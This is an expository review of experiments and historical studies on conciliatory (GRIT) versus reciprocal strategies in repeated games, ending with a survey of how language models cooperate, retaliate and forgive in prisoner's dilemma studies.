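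The psychologist Morton Deutsch compared a policy of turning the other cheek with deterrence and with a nonpunitive policy, which defends itself without striking back. In some conditions the opponent was a "reformed sinner" who had started aggressively. Deutsch automated a second version of the experiment because the first had agreed so closely with what the experimenters expected. Most results held up, but turning the other cheek after an aggressive start was less effective than before. This result is among the most relevant to GRIT, because a player who wants to end a feud they helped to start is in the reformed sinner's position.

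People's motives explain some of the differences between experiments. In 1975, Kuhlman and Marshello sorted people by whether they cared about both players' points, only their own, or doing better than the other player. The first group cooperated more with a partner who always cooperated than with one who played tit-for-tat, probably because a tit-for-tat player overreacts to occasional lapses by well-meaning people. Tit-for-tat worked best with people who cared only about their own points. It failed with those who wanted to win, since mutual cooperation gives them no lead.

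The average result for a group of students therefore depends on how many of each kind are in it. If announced and repeated concessions bring no return, a GRIT player can also infer that the partner is more likely to be someone who wants to come out ahead. Tit-for-tat will not win over such a partner either, but it will at least limit the loss.

Self-interested players seem to notice how responsive an opponent is. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* describes an experiment in which 41 West German adolescents each played three games of 100 rounds against a computer. The computer reciprocated only with some probability, using two versions of this strategy that called for different responses from a self-interested player. Cooperation differed between the versions as self-interest would predict, both between people and when the same person played against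 both. This is some support for the rule derived earlier that cooperation benefits a player only when the partner is responsive enough. It also points to a risk for generous players, since people can detect fairly small changes in how often an opponent reciprocates.

Two other experiments tried rules between GRIT and tit-for-tat. In one, by Komorita and Mechling in 1967, the opponent cooperated unconditionally for a while before switching to tit-for-tat. People cooperated more after this introduction, and longer introductions, up to ten rounds, had a larger effect. This supports beginning with concessions and reciprocating later, but it does not show that concessions work after a long feud.

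In the other study, Bixenstine and Gaebelein (1971) programmed an opponent to retaliate against 60 percent of first defections, 80 percent of second ones and every third one in a row. After a run of defections, it returned to cooperation just as gradually. This drew more cooperation than immediate tit-for-tat. The strategy also limits the damage from a constant defector better than generous tit-for-tat does. Against such a partner in the donation game, it loses an average of 0.6 points in total by forgiving, while a player with g = ⅓ loses a third of a point in every round (own calculation, assuming no errors). An opponent that retaliated slowly but forgave quickly did badly, because people learned to defect until it retaliated and then cooperate once to end the retaliation.

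The gradual return to cooperation has a drawback when two such players meet in a lock-in. One friendly move brings a friendly answer only 60 percent of the time, and three are needed for certainty. The experiments that favour slow retaliation therefore give a conciliatory player a further reason to persist.

All of these experiments used scripted opponents, so no one suffered losses from the scripted concessions. A government that follows GRIT has to keep conceding while critics object to its losses, and it may give up early. Most participants were students playing for little or no money. This did not necessarily exaggerate cooperation, since the bargainers in Deutsch's report cooperated more for money than for points, but behavior at laboratory stakes is weak evidence of how states act when their security is at risk. Participants also saw every move accurately. They could misjudge the motive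 behind a concession but could not miss the concession itself, so these experiments test whether GRIT can overcome distrust far more than whether it can withstand errors of perception.

### Disputes between states

The best-known examples of GRIT, the exchanges between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963 and Gorbachev's initiatives in the 1980s, are single cases that people cite because relations improved afterwards. Systematic studies instead start from a list of disputes. The inter-state research that Patchen reviewed, like the laboratory research, favoured reciprocating in general and taking initiatives when both sides are locked into conflict, but other studies suggest that the timing of those initiatives is harder to get right.

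Leng and Wheeler (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, used records of events in twenty serious twentieth-century disputes between pairs of states to classify the states' strategies as bullying, reciprocating, appeasing or trial-and-error. Reciprocating was the most effective way for a state to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, and it worked especially well against a bully. They suggest that saving face and the general norm of reciprocity between states help explain this. A bully that makes a concession in return for one can present it as a fair exchange, which is harder after giving in to a threat.

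Success in the historical studies is closer to points earned than to cooperation elicited. Appeasement might calm an opponent, but it counts as a failure if the state loses what the dispute was about. This may be why GRIT looks better in the laboratory results than in the historical ones.

Appeasement is also a poor stand-in for GRIT. An appeasing state gives way under pressure, whereas Osgood wanted a state that could still defend itself to take small steps that nobody had demanded. Leng and Wheeler's comparison is evidence against yielding to a bully, but it does not show whether a programme of limited initiatives would have done better or worse than tit-for-tat.

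Leng (1993), in *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, comes closer to that question by asking when reciprocating strategies succeed in militarised crises. They were more successful when the state held back cooperative initiatives until it had shown its resolve, combined carrots and sticks, and stated its intentions openly to remove ambiguity. Osgood would have welcomed only the open statement of intentions, because he wanted the initiative to come first and thought that threats and promises undermine each other.

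The laboratory finding about powerful players fits Leng's result quite well. If a concession from someone who looks weak invites exploitation, a state may need to show that it can resist before it offers anything. But showing resolve first, which works in a crisis, may not be right for a long rivalry. A crisis leaves little time for the repeated steps GRIT depends on, and an opponent who has just issued an ultimatum is likely to read a concession as surrender. In a quieter period, two heavily armed rivals may already be convinced of each other's resolve. A state should probably avoid starting a GRIT programme during a confrontation.

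A list of crises also leaves out the disputes that early conciliation kept from becoming crises. If initiatives often succeed before anyone mobilises, a study of militarised crises will contain mainly the initiatives that failed. Accounts of single successes have the opposite bias.

Some of the apparent success of reciprocity may also come from the easier task facing the states that used it. According to Leng, the states most likely to reciprocate were democracies that were either defending the status quo or had already changed it in their favour by a fait accompli. Such states can succeed by keeping things as they are, while their opponents have to force a change.

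Leng also found that the outcome of a crisis matched what one would expect from combining the two sides' decision rules, so it is risky to recommend a strategy without knowing the opponent's. In *Reciprocating Influence Strategies*, a chapter of a separate book on crises, Leng (1993) reports that states tended to respond in kind to both coercion and accommodation, and did better when they based their strategy on that expectation. A state in a feud therefore has a fair chance of seeing its concessions returned, but also its threats.

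### Whether superpowers returned friendly moves

Event data can be used to study how governments treat each other between crises. Researchers, or more recently computer programs, read news reports and score each action by one government towards another for how friendly or hostile it was. Researchers can then use the scores as a time series to check whether one government becomes more cooperative after the other does.

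In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman examined relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989 and found that the three powers practised strategic reciprocity and that it was effective. They also noted that game theorists, psychologists and quantitative researchers had all arrived at much the same advice, to combine cooperative initiatives with reciprocal responses.

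Reciprocity is hard to detect in such data. Two governments that each repeat last month's policy can appear to be responding to each other when they are only following bureaucratic routine. Governments may also act on what they expect the other to do next, so a response can come before the move that prompted it. Goldstein and Freeman (1991) set out these rival explanations in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* and criticised earlier studies for errors in specification and measurement and for leaving out China. If Washington makes a concession to Moscow because of something Beijing did, a study of only Washington and Moscow may lead to the wrong conclusion about both.

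Errors in the data tend to make reciprocity look weaker than it is. Suppose that half of all moves are cooperative, that a government's true responsiveness is 0.5, and that coders misclassify one move in ten at random. The measured responsiveness would be only 0.32 (own calculation). With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.95, a concession is worth making if responsiveness is above about 0.35, so an analyst relying on the measured figure would wrongly conclude that initiatives were not worthwhile. Governments that judge a rival from patchy intelligence can make the same mistake.

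A state can also practice reciprocity without answering every hostile act. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, used two large event datasets to estimate thresholds of hostility below which the United States and the Soviet Union were unlikely to retaliate. Such a threshold is a form of forgiveness that depends on the size of the provocation instead of chance. A minor incident misread as hostile stays below the threshold and does not escalate, while a serious attack still brings a response. However, a rival who learns the threshold can keep its provocations just below it. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem because nobody knows in advance which defections its user will forgive.

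Some states respond to cooperation with hostility. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, built weekly series from machine-coded news about the war in Bosnia between 1992 and 1995. They looked for reciprocity and also for its inverse, which they call bullying, where a side becomes more aggressive when others cooperate and more cooperative when others are hostile. Responsiveness is then negative, so a side that makes a concession loses what it gave up and then faces more aggression. A longer series of concessions would only add to the loss. The first few steps of a GRIT programme should therefore be small enough to reveal such a partner without much loss, and the side taking them should watch whether the partner's behaviour gets worse as well as whether it improves.

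## Experiments with errors and uncertain intentions

Participants in the GRIT experiments saw every move correctly, so they never had to ask whether a defection was an accident. Other experimenters have made players' intentions uncertain, either by changing moves at random or by hiding what the partner stands to gain from cheating.

### Giving slightly more than one receives

Van Lange and colleagues tested generosity in a donation game. In each round, the participant and a partner had ten coins each and chose how many to give to the other, so they could cooperate by degrees. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a whole guilder to the other player, so the benefit of giving was twice the cost. The partner was a computer program presented as another person. It gave six coins in the first round. After that, one version played tit-for-tat by giving what the participant had given in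 the previous round, and the other gave one coin more.

Every sixth round, eight times in 53 rounds, the program took two coins out of a gift. It never added any. Depending on the condition, it cut only the participant's gifts, only the partner's, or alternated between the two. Participants knew this could happen, and they were told when their own gift had been cut but not when the partner's had. The table shows the average number of coins the 184 participants meant to give.

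| Partner's rule | No errors | Errors in both players' gifts | Errors in participant's gifts | Errors in partner's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| Tit-for-tat plus one coin | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

Errors reduced cooperation with the tit-for-tat partner by about a third but had no significant effect on cooperation with the generous partner. This difference appeared after only two errors. In games without errors, people cooperated slightly more with the tit-for-tat partner than with the generous one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

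Van Lange and colleagues think that the extra coin communicates trust and good intentions, which makes participants readier to excuse a poor gift. Participants did rate the tit-for-tat partner as less kind and more selfish when there were errors, while their opinion of the generous partner hardly changed. But a participant who always returned exactly what they received would produce much the same result. With a tit-for-tat partner, the two coins lost to an error would never be recovered. With the generous partner, gifts would return to their old level within four rounds, and the next error comes only after six (own working). Participants also rated the partner after the game, so their good opinion may have been as much a result of the cooperation as a cause.

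The generous partner earned almost as much as the tit-for-tat partner or slightly more, averaging 7.97 guilders a round against 7.86 over all conditions. The participants who met the generous partner earned 8.80 instead of 7.72 (own calculation from the joint totals). Generosity therefore did not reduce the generous player's earnings, but nearly all of the gain went to the other side. Generosity helped less in an earlier experiment by the same researchers that also included positive errors, where it raised the pair's joint earnings but did not draw more cooperation than tit-for-tat. Positive errors already have some of the same effect as generosity, so giving an extra coin adds less.

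Klapwijk and Van Lange, in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, replaced the coins with a task that took some effort. A participant and a simulated partner took turns delivering each other's parcels across a map of a city, and each delivery took 5 to 25 seconds. For every second it took, the person delivering earned €0.60 and the sender lost €1.40, so a quick delivery was a favour. The euros were hypothetical, but participants believed that earning more would improve their chances in a raffle. Roadblocks sometimes added seven seconds to the partner's journey, and the participant could not see whether a roadblock or dawdling had made a parcel late.

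In one of the two experiments, 122 people played nine rounds, and half of them encountered errors in three of those rounds. A tit-for-tat partner took as long as the participant had taken in the previous round, a generous partner four seconds less, and a stingy partner four seconds more. Errors lowered trust in the tit-for-tat partner from 4.2 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale but left trust in the generous partner at about 4.2. When there were errors, participants gradually sped up for the generous partner but not for the other two. However, the generous partner's lead over tit-for-tat was not significant when averaged over all rounds and over the conditions with and without errors.

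The other experiment, with 204 people, included a partner who intended to deliver in about nine seconds whatever the participant did. Errors reduced cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner but did not significantly affect cooperation with this one. Klapwijk and Van Lange conclude that earlier research underrated unconditional kindness.

The partners themselves, however, would generally have earned more by playing tit-for-tat. Judging by average delivery times, the unconditional partner would have gained roughly €8 a round without errors, compared with €11 for tit-for-tat. Zero here is what each side earns if both deliver as slowly as possible. The two strategies would have earned about the same when a quarter of the partner's deliveries went wrong, and €7 against €10 when half did. The four-seconds-faster partner would have earned slightly less than tit-for-tat, at about €10 against €11, with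 or without errors (own calculations). Eight or nine rounds may be too few for the investment in trust to pay off.

Participants saw the generous partner as weaker than the tit-for-tat partner, but how strong a partner seemed had almost no correlation with how much participants cooperated. Trust and positive feelings correlated more clearly with cooperation. These results should reassure a player who fears that concessions look weak. However, players in this game could not threaten each other, and perceived weakness may matter more between armed rivals.

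Most participants behaved much like tit-for-tat players themselves. About 59 percent stayed within four seconds of their partner's level of cooperation on average. Klapwijk and Van Lange ask why so many people reciprocate this way if it works so badly when errors occur. They suggest one possible reason is that a single generous player is enough to rescue a pair's cooperation, so each waits for the other to take the initiative. They compare this to the deadlock between Israelis and Palestinians.

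### Waiting for a second defection

The partners in the Dutch experiments were programs with fixed rules. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber instead had 384 people play against one another in a Harvard laboratory, which shows what rules people choose for themselves. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer introduced implementation errors by switching each move to its opposite with probability 1/8. It told players when it had switched their move, but their partners saw only the resulting move and had to guess whether it was intended.

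A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4. Two further groups played at the highest ratio, one with an error rate of 1/16 and the other with no errors. Most people played about ten games of about eight rounds, with a new partner for each game, and earned $22 on average.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which means waiting before punishing, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after punishing. They measured leniency by how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection. They measured forgiveness by how often a player who had started out cooperating, been exploited and defected in the previous round cooperated again. The table covers the last four games of each session, after people had some time to learn.

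| Benefit/cost | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

In games with errors where cooperation could be profitable, people did not retaliate after a partner's first defection in 63 to 77 percent of cases. In comparable games without errors, including two earlier experiments, the figure was only 13 to 42 percent. Many participants wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time and defected only after two or three defections.

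It makes sense to wait for a second defection before retaliating. Suppose that 23 percent of partners always try to defect, the share that Fudenberg and colleagues estimate for the highest ratio, and that the rest always try to cooperate. If a partner cooperates once and then defects once, the two observations cancel out, and the chance that the partner is a constant defector is still 23 percent. A second defection in a row raises it to 68 percent (own calculation). By waiting one more round, a player learns a great deal but risks one more loss.

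The researchers estimated which mix of twenty candidate strategies best fitted the players' moves. At the highest ratio with the 1/8 error rate, the most common cooperative strategy was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. About 20 percent of players used it, while 7 percent used plain tit-for-tat. Nobody seemed to use Pavlov, which theorists had favoured for this setting.

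Few people seemed to forgive at random, as generous tit-for-tat prescribes. A further analysis suggested that most of the leniency came from players counting their partner's recent defections. Players who count excuse isolated accidents more often than a run of deliberate defections, but a partner can learn how many defections they tolerate. For example, a tit-for-two-tats player never punishes someone who alternates between defection and cooperation.

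The next table shows the average points per game that some of these rules would have earned against the estimated mix of partners at the 1/8 error rate. Unlike Grim, Lenient Grim starts defecting permanently only after two consecutive rounds that contain a defection.

| Rule | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
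| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Lenient Grim | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Pavlov | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, always defecting earned the most and was the most common rule, used by 29 percent of players. The earlier condition for a worthwhile concession, that wrb exceeds c, helps explain why. With w at 7/8 and responsiveness at 3/4, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is worthwhile only if the benefit is at least 1.52 times the cost (own calculation), slightly above the ratio in this treatment.

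At a ratio of 4, constant defectors earned 29 percent less than tit-for-two-tats players, yet almost a quarter of the participants still seemed to defect constantly. Fudenberg and colleagues think these people never learned that they could have earned more by cooperating. Constant defection is the best reply to partners who ignore a player's moves, and a player who hardly ever cooperates gets no chance to discover that partners do respond.

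The lenient rules won by very little. At the highest ratio, tit-for-tat earned only about 2 percent less than tit-for-two-tats, probably because most partners of tit-for-tat players were already lenient and ended quarrels for them. A few rules that were more exploitative would have done slightly better than the lenient ones. At a ratio of 4, a player who defected once at the start and then used tit-for-two-tats would have gained another 0.2 percent, but nobody seems to have tried it.

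At the end of each session, participants could give money to a stranger and get nothing in return. Those who gave more had not been more lenient in the game, so generosity does not explain the leniency. Participants seem to have been lenient because it raised their own payoffs. This is encouraging for governments and firms, which may have strategic reasons to be lenient even if they are not generous.

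People were more lenient and more forgiving at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8. Significantly more players used lenient strategies (82 percent against 63) and forgiving ones (78 against 57), though the differences measured directly from people's moves were not clearly significant. The researchers call the pattern surprising. It may arise because players can safely forgive less when errors are common, but this effect is too small to explain much. For generous tit-for-tat in this game, the safe limit on forgiveness falls only from 67 to 62 percent (own calculation).

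### Paying the victim back

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the Harvard data in *It's Payback Time*, adding a strategy called Payback to the list. A player following Payback who has defected against a cooperating partner makes up for it by cooperating while the partner defects.

Payback, which Bigoni and colleagues present as an often-neglected strategy, prescribes the same moves as contrite tit-for-tat in every situation (own working). The player who owes a payment under Payback is the one in bad standing under contrite tit-for-tat. The reanalysis by Bigoni and colleagues is therefore evidence about whether real people practise contrition.

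Some players seem to use Payback. When Bigoni and colleagues added it to the strategies with a substantial share in the original estimates, it accounted for 7 to 17 percent of players, depending on the treatment, and the share of tit-for-tat dropped to zero in four of the six treatments. Payback and tit-for-tat are hard to tell apart in short games because both punish a defection at once and stop when the partner cooperates. They differ mainly in what the offender does next. Tit-for-two-tats and similar lenient rules kept most of their players at the higher ratios.

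Contrition helps considerably when both players practise it. At a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, two Payback players can expect 38.8 points each per game, compared with 30.6 for two tit-for-tat players and 19.6 for two Grim players. Two players who never make errors earn 48 each.

Payback also explains a pattern that had puzzled Fudenberg and colleagues. Cooperation rose most between ratios of 1.5 and 2, although tit-for-tat becomes a reasonable gamble only at 2.5. A rule is a reasonable gamble here if it beats constant defection when half the other players use it and half always defect. Payback meets that standard somewhere between 1.5 and 2, since the share of other players who must use it for it to beat constant defection falls from 81 percent at 1.5 to 40 percent at 2.

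The two papers disagree about the lowest ratio. Fudenberg and colleagues say that constant defection is the only equilibrium there. Bigoni and colleagues calculate that Payback is one too, but only barely, since it needs a continuation probability of at least 0.85 and the experiment used 0.875. Either way, few people would risk a rule that works only if four out of five others have chosen it.

Conditions in this experiment were close to ideal for contrition, because both players saw the actual move and players who defected knew whether they had meant to. Contrition would not have helped against misreadings, but the participants' leniency would have, because letting a single defection pass works whether the other player defected or only seemed to.

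### Concessions to a partner with hidden motives

In the Harvard game, everyone faced the same payoffs, and players were unsure about individual moves. In Yoder and Haynes's test of Kydd's two-round model, players saw every move exactly as their partner had made it but did not know whether the partner was benign or hostile.

The 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, played between 24 and 43 games each with randomly chosen partners. The computer gave each player the payoffs of a benign or a hostile type and told them the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The second round was always worth up to a dollar, and the stakes of the first round were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as large. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were correct, and said how sure they were.

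Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, which matched the main prediction. At the lowest stakes, many hostile players conceded as well, and benign players made fewer than 60 percent of all first-round concessions. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85 percent of the concessions, but they were much less willing to concede. Participants seemed to understand this, since a concession raised their trust more when the other player had given up more to make it.

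Cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. According to the model, two benign players should always end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. With trust at one third and intermediate stakes, however, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs ended in conflict. At that level of trust, a concession should perfectly distinguish benign players from others when the stakes are 0.8 or 1. The results therefore gave little support to Kydd's claim that benign states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first, even though players could see the payoffs on a screen and the moves contained no errors.

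A benign player does better by cooperating in the second round only if the partner is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate too, so it is not enough to know that the partner is probably benign. If 85 percent of the players who conceded are benign, those benign players must cooperate at least 59 percent of the time to reach that threshold, and if only 60 percent are benign, they must do so 83 percent of the time (own calculations, assuming that hostile players defect). A player who suspects that the partner is still nervous may therefore defect even after a convincing concession.

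The researchers' preliminary trials used only the lowest level of trust, and reassurance worked best at smaller stakes than the model had predicted. Real players apparently fear a given risk more than the model implies they should. A government that calculates the ideal size of a first concession from its own estimate of the rival's trust should perhaps make a somewhat smaller one and expect to repeat it.

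Yoder and Haynes designed the experiment as an easy test, reasoning that a theory that fails with clear rules and known probabilities is unlikely to do well outside the experiment. They conclude that costly signals reduce the security dilemma without removing it. The participants risked at most a couple of dollars per round, so fear of a serious loss can hardly explain their caution. They may have been cautious because the game was unfamiliar, or because they disliked being cheated for reasons that had little to do with the amount.

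### When starting small costs more than it saves

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of small first steps in a repeated trust game. A sender decides how much to trust a receiver, who either returns the favour or keeps the proceeds. Senders could choose no, low, medium or high trust in the gradual version, but only no trust or high trust in the binary version.

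In the baseline payoffs, a sender who did not trust kept 24 points. Low trust earned the sender 32 if the receiver returned it and 20 if not, while high trust earned 56 if returned and nothing if not. One of the eight receivers in each group was a computer that always returned trust, and the senders knew this. Senders therefore always had some chance of meeting a reliable partner, but only the gradual version let them test for one while risking few points.

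Most senders in the gradual games followed a recognisable strategy. The largest group started low and raised the stakes after each return, as the theory advises, and these senders earned more than the others. But the option to start small increased the two sides' joint earnings in only one of the four pairs of treatments. In that pair, the reward for trust was low and three of the eight receivers were computers that always cheated. Under those conditions, many senders in the binary version refused to trust at all. In the other three pairs, the option either made no difference to joint earnings or reduced them.

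This is because full trust is often less risky than it looks. A sender who trusts a cheat loses once and then stops, but one who trusts an honest receiver gains in every round. With the baseline payoffs, going straight to high trust is worthwhile if at least 16 percent of receivers are reliable. Reliable computer-played receivers already made up 12.5 percent of the total, so only about 4 percent of the human receivers had to be honest. In the treatment where starting small helped, 42 percent of the human receivers had to be honest.

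In theory, the option to start small never leaves a sender worse off, but an honest receiver earns less when the sender is cautious: 22 points for returning low trust, compared with 42 for returning high trust. Kartal and colleagues apply this to microcredit, where lenders begin with very small loans and increase them after each repayment. A lender that cares about its borrowers might do better to begin with larger loans.

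The experiment supports GRIT's small steps when trust is really low, which was the situation Osgood addressed. If two parties have only drifted apart after a misunderstanding, they may lose more through a long series of tests than they would risk by restoring cooperation at once.

### What the players could not tell each other

Participants in the Harvard game knew when the computer had switched their moves but could not tell their partners. They could apologise only by cooperating while the partner punished them, as Payback prescribes. The simulated partners in the coin and parcel games gave no explanations either, and Yoder and Haynes note that their participants could not communicate. Announcements did increase cooperation in Betz's arms race game, but that game had no errors.

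A player can easily claim, falsely, that a defection was an accident. If the partner accepted every such excuse, the player could defect in every round and apologise each time. In the running example, with an error rate of 1/8, a tit-for-tat player can accept at most 56 percent of these excuses without making constant defection profitable (own calculation). A better policy is to accept the first excuse and become stricter if the accidents continue, which is close to what the lenient participants did without hearing any excuses.

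In Osgood's strategy, a player announces each concession before making it, so the partner can compare the announcement with the move. When a player has announced ten concessions and delivered nine, the partner has some reason to treat the missing one as an accident. A hostile player could build the same record only by making most of the concessions. Advance notice should therefore offset errors better than apologies do, provided the partner reads most of the moves correctly. If the partner misreads them because it is convinced of the player's bad faith, the announcements will look like lies.

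These experiments give uneven support to GRIT's other parts. The extra coin is a small, persistent concession, and it worked well against negative noise, but the players had no history when it began. Yoder and Haynes tested the size of a first step without the chance to repeat it. The Harvard measure of forgiveness comes closest to testing how people end a feud, and people were much less forgiving than lenient. At a ratio of 2, they excused a first defection 63 percent of the time but, once they had begun to punish, returned to cooperation in only 18 percent of rounds. If that rate stayed constant, a player would punish for five or six rounds on average (own calculation), which is most of a typical game. People who know that errors occur seem to need little advice about excusing a first offence, but they have more to learn from Osgood about what to do after they have started retaliating.

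## How language models respond to concessions and defections

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, plays a repeated game by reading the rules and the moves so far, then writing its next move. Four behaviors matter for choosing between GRIT and tit-for-tat: whether the model cooperates on the first move, how it reacts to a single defection, whether it returns to cooperation after a feud, and how it responds to an unprompted concession after mutual defection. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure the first well and the second and third partly, but none isolates the fourth.

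### Who played whom

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest study. Its fixed opponents include generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.1 and suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments in which successful players multiplied. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tests language models in a tournament against classical strategies, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares small models with people.

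Two studies from November 2026 let the models exchange messages. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues gave models a scripted outcome, let them apologise, and recorded their next move. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube ran whole games in which moves sometimes went wrong.

| Study | Models | Opponents | Rounds | Prompt | Errors |
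|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, July 2025 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | Ten fixed rules and other models | 10, 25 or 75% chance of ending each round, at most 30 rounds | Moves called C and D, chance of ending stated | None, but one opponent plays at random |
| Singh and colleagues, September 2025 | Not named | 240 classical strategies, other models, ten people | 50, or a 5% chance of ending each round | Names the prisoner's dilemma | None reported |
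| Affonso, April 2026 | 25, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 fixed rules; 16 mostly cheaper models also play each other | 10 | Neutral letters for moves, length stated | None |
| Gao and Raffo, October 2026 | Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE, Qwen 2.5 7B | Another language-model agent | 100 | Moves called blue and yellow, instruction to choose as a person would | None |
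| Ufeoshi and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 3 | The same model | One move after a scripted outcome | Names the game, options A and B, penalties instead of points | None |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, November 2026 | Gemma-3-12B | The same model | 30, length not stated | A hidden persona: neutral, benevolent or deceptive | 10% of moves flipped |

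### Cooperating on the first move

Models differ widely in their opening moves. The next table gives Affonso's percentages for six models, pooled over ten games, four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Cooperates in round 1 | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 93 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 72 | 1.5 |
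| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 78 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 63 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 13 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

The game had a known length of ten rounds, and some models responded to this by defecting at the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. Conceding to a model that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro gains nothing late in a game of known length.

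The chance of future rounds can also change the opening move. When Payne and Alloui-Cros set a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2 percent of its moves. Three-quarters of all moves in such short games are first moves, so it opened with cooperation at most 3 percent of the time (own calculation). Defecting was sensible, because with these payoffs tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds, and here it was one-quarter. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 percent of the time, more than in the longer games, and the other players drove it out of the population.

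Small models can cooperate more than people do without being good at reciprocity. In the human data Gao and Raffo used, people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed every round. Qwen cooperated 100 percent of the time in both settings, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 percent) than with a fixed one (28 percent). Because a pair that always cooperates produces no defections, Qwen's results don't show whether it would forgive one.

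### Reacting to a single defection

The best-known result concerns GPT-4, a model from 2023. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play games of fixed length against each other, simple strategies and people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 as particularly unforgiving because it switches permanently to defection after one bad interaction, even if the other player later cooperates. This strategy, called GRIM, does very badly when moves go wrong.

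Older models varied in how they responded to defection. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found in *Nicer than Humans* that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the opponent defected less than 30 percent of the time, while Llama 3 was exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated.

Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 seems to retaliate after even a first defection. In Affonso's games, it always cooperated in round 1 but only 71 percent of the time in round 2. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated about 73 percent of the time in round 2 of the prisoner's dilemma games (own calculation), because at least three of the thirteen opponents there open with defection and a fourth does so half the time. People in comparable games without errors excused a first defection 13 to 42 percent of the time.

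Affonso classifies the Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders close to GRIM, because the Gemini models cooperate even less often after a defection. This distinction is doubtful, because a strict tit-for-tat player never cooperates after a defection either. When a partner who has defected starts cooperating again, tit-for-tat resumes cooperating and GRIM does not, but the pooled figures don't show how the models respond in that case. A GRIM player who meets only constant cooperators and constant defectors would have the same perfect score as a tit-for-tat player.

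Payne and Alloui-Cros give more useful figures because they separate rounds by what both players did. The percentages below show how likely a model was to cooperate in the next round, in tournaments with a 10 percent chance of ending each round.

| Model and company | After partner exploits it | After it exploits partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, mostly fixed rules | 16 | 33 | 9 |
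| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly fixed rules | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly models | 47 | 32 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly models | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly models | 63 | 65 | 40 |

GPT-4o mini forgave exploitation three times as often among other models as among fixed rules. A model's forgiveness therefore depends on the opponent, and probably on the whole record of the game, whereas the g of generous tit-for-tat is a fixed number. GPT-4o mini and Gemini also forgave more when Payne and Alloui-Cros kept a random player in the population (23 and 11 percent). The models may be making allowances for erratic behaviour, but the researchers ran each tournament only once.

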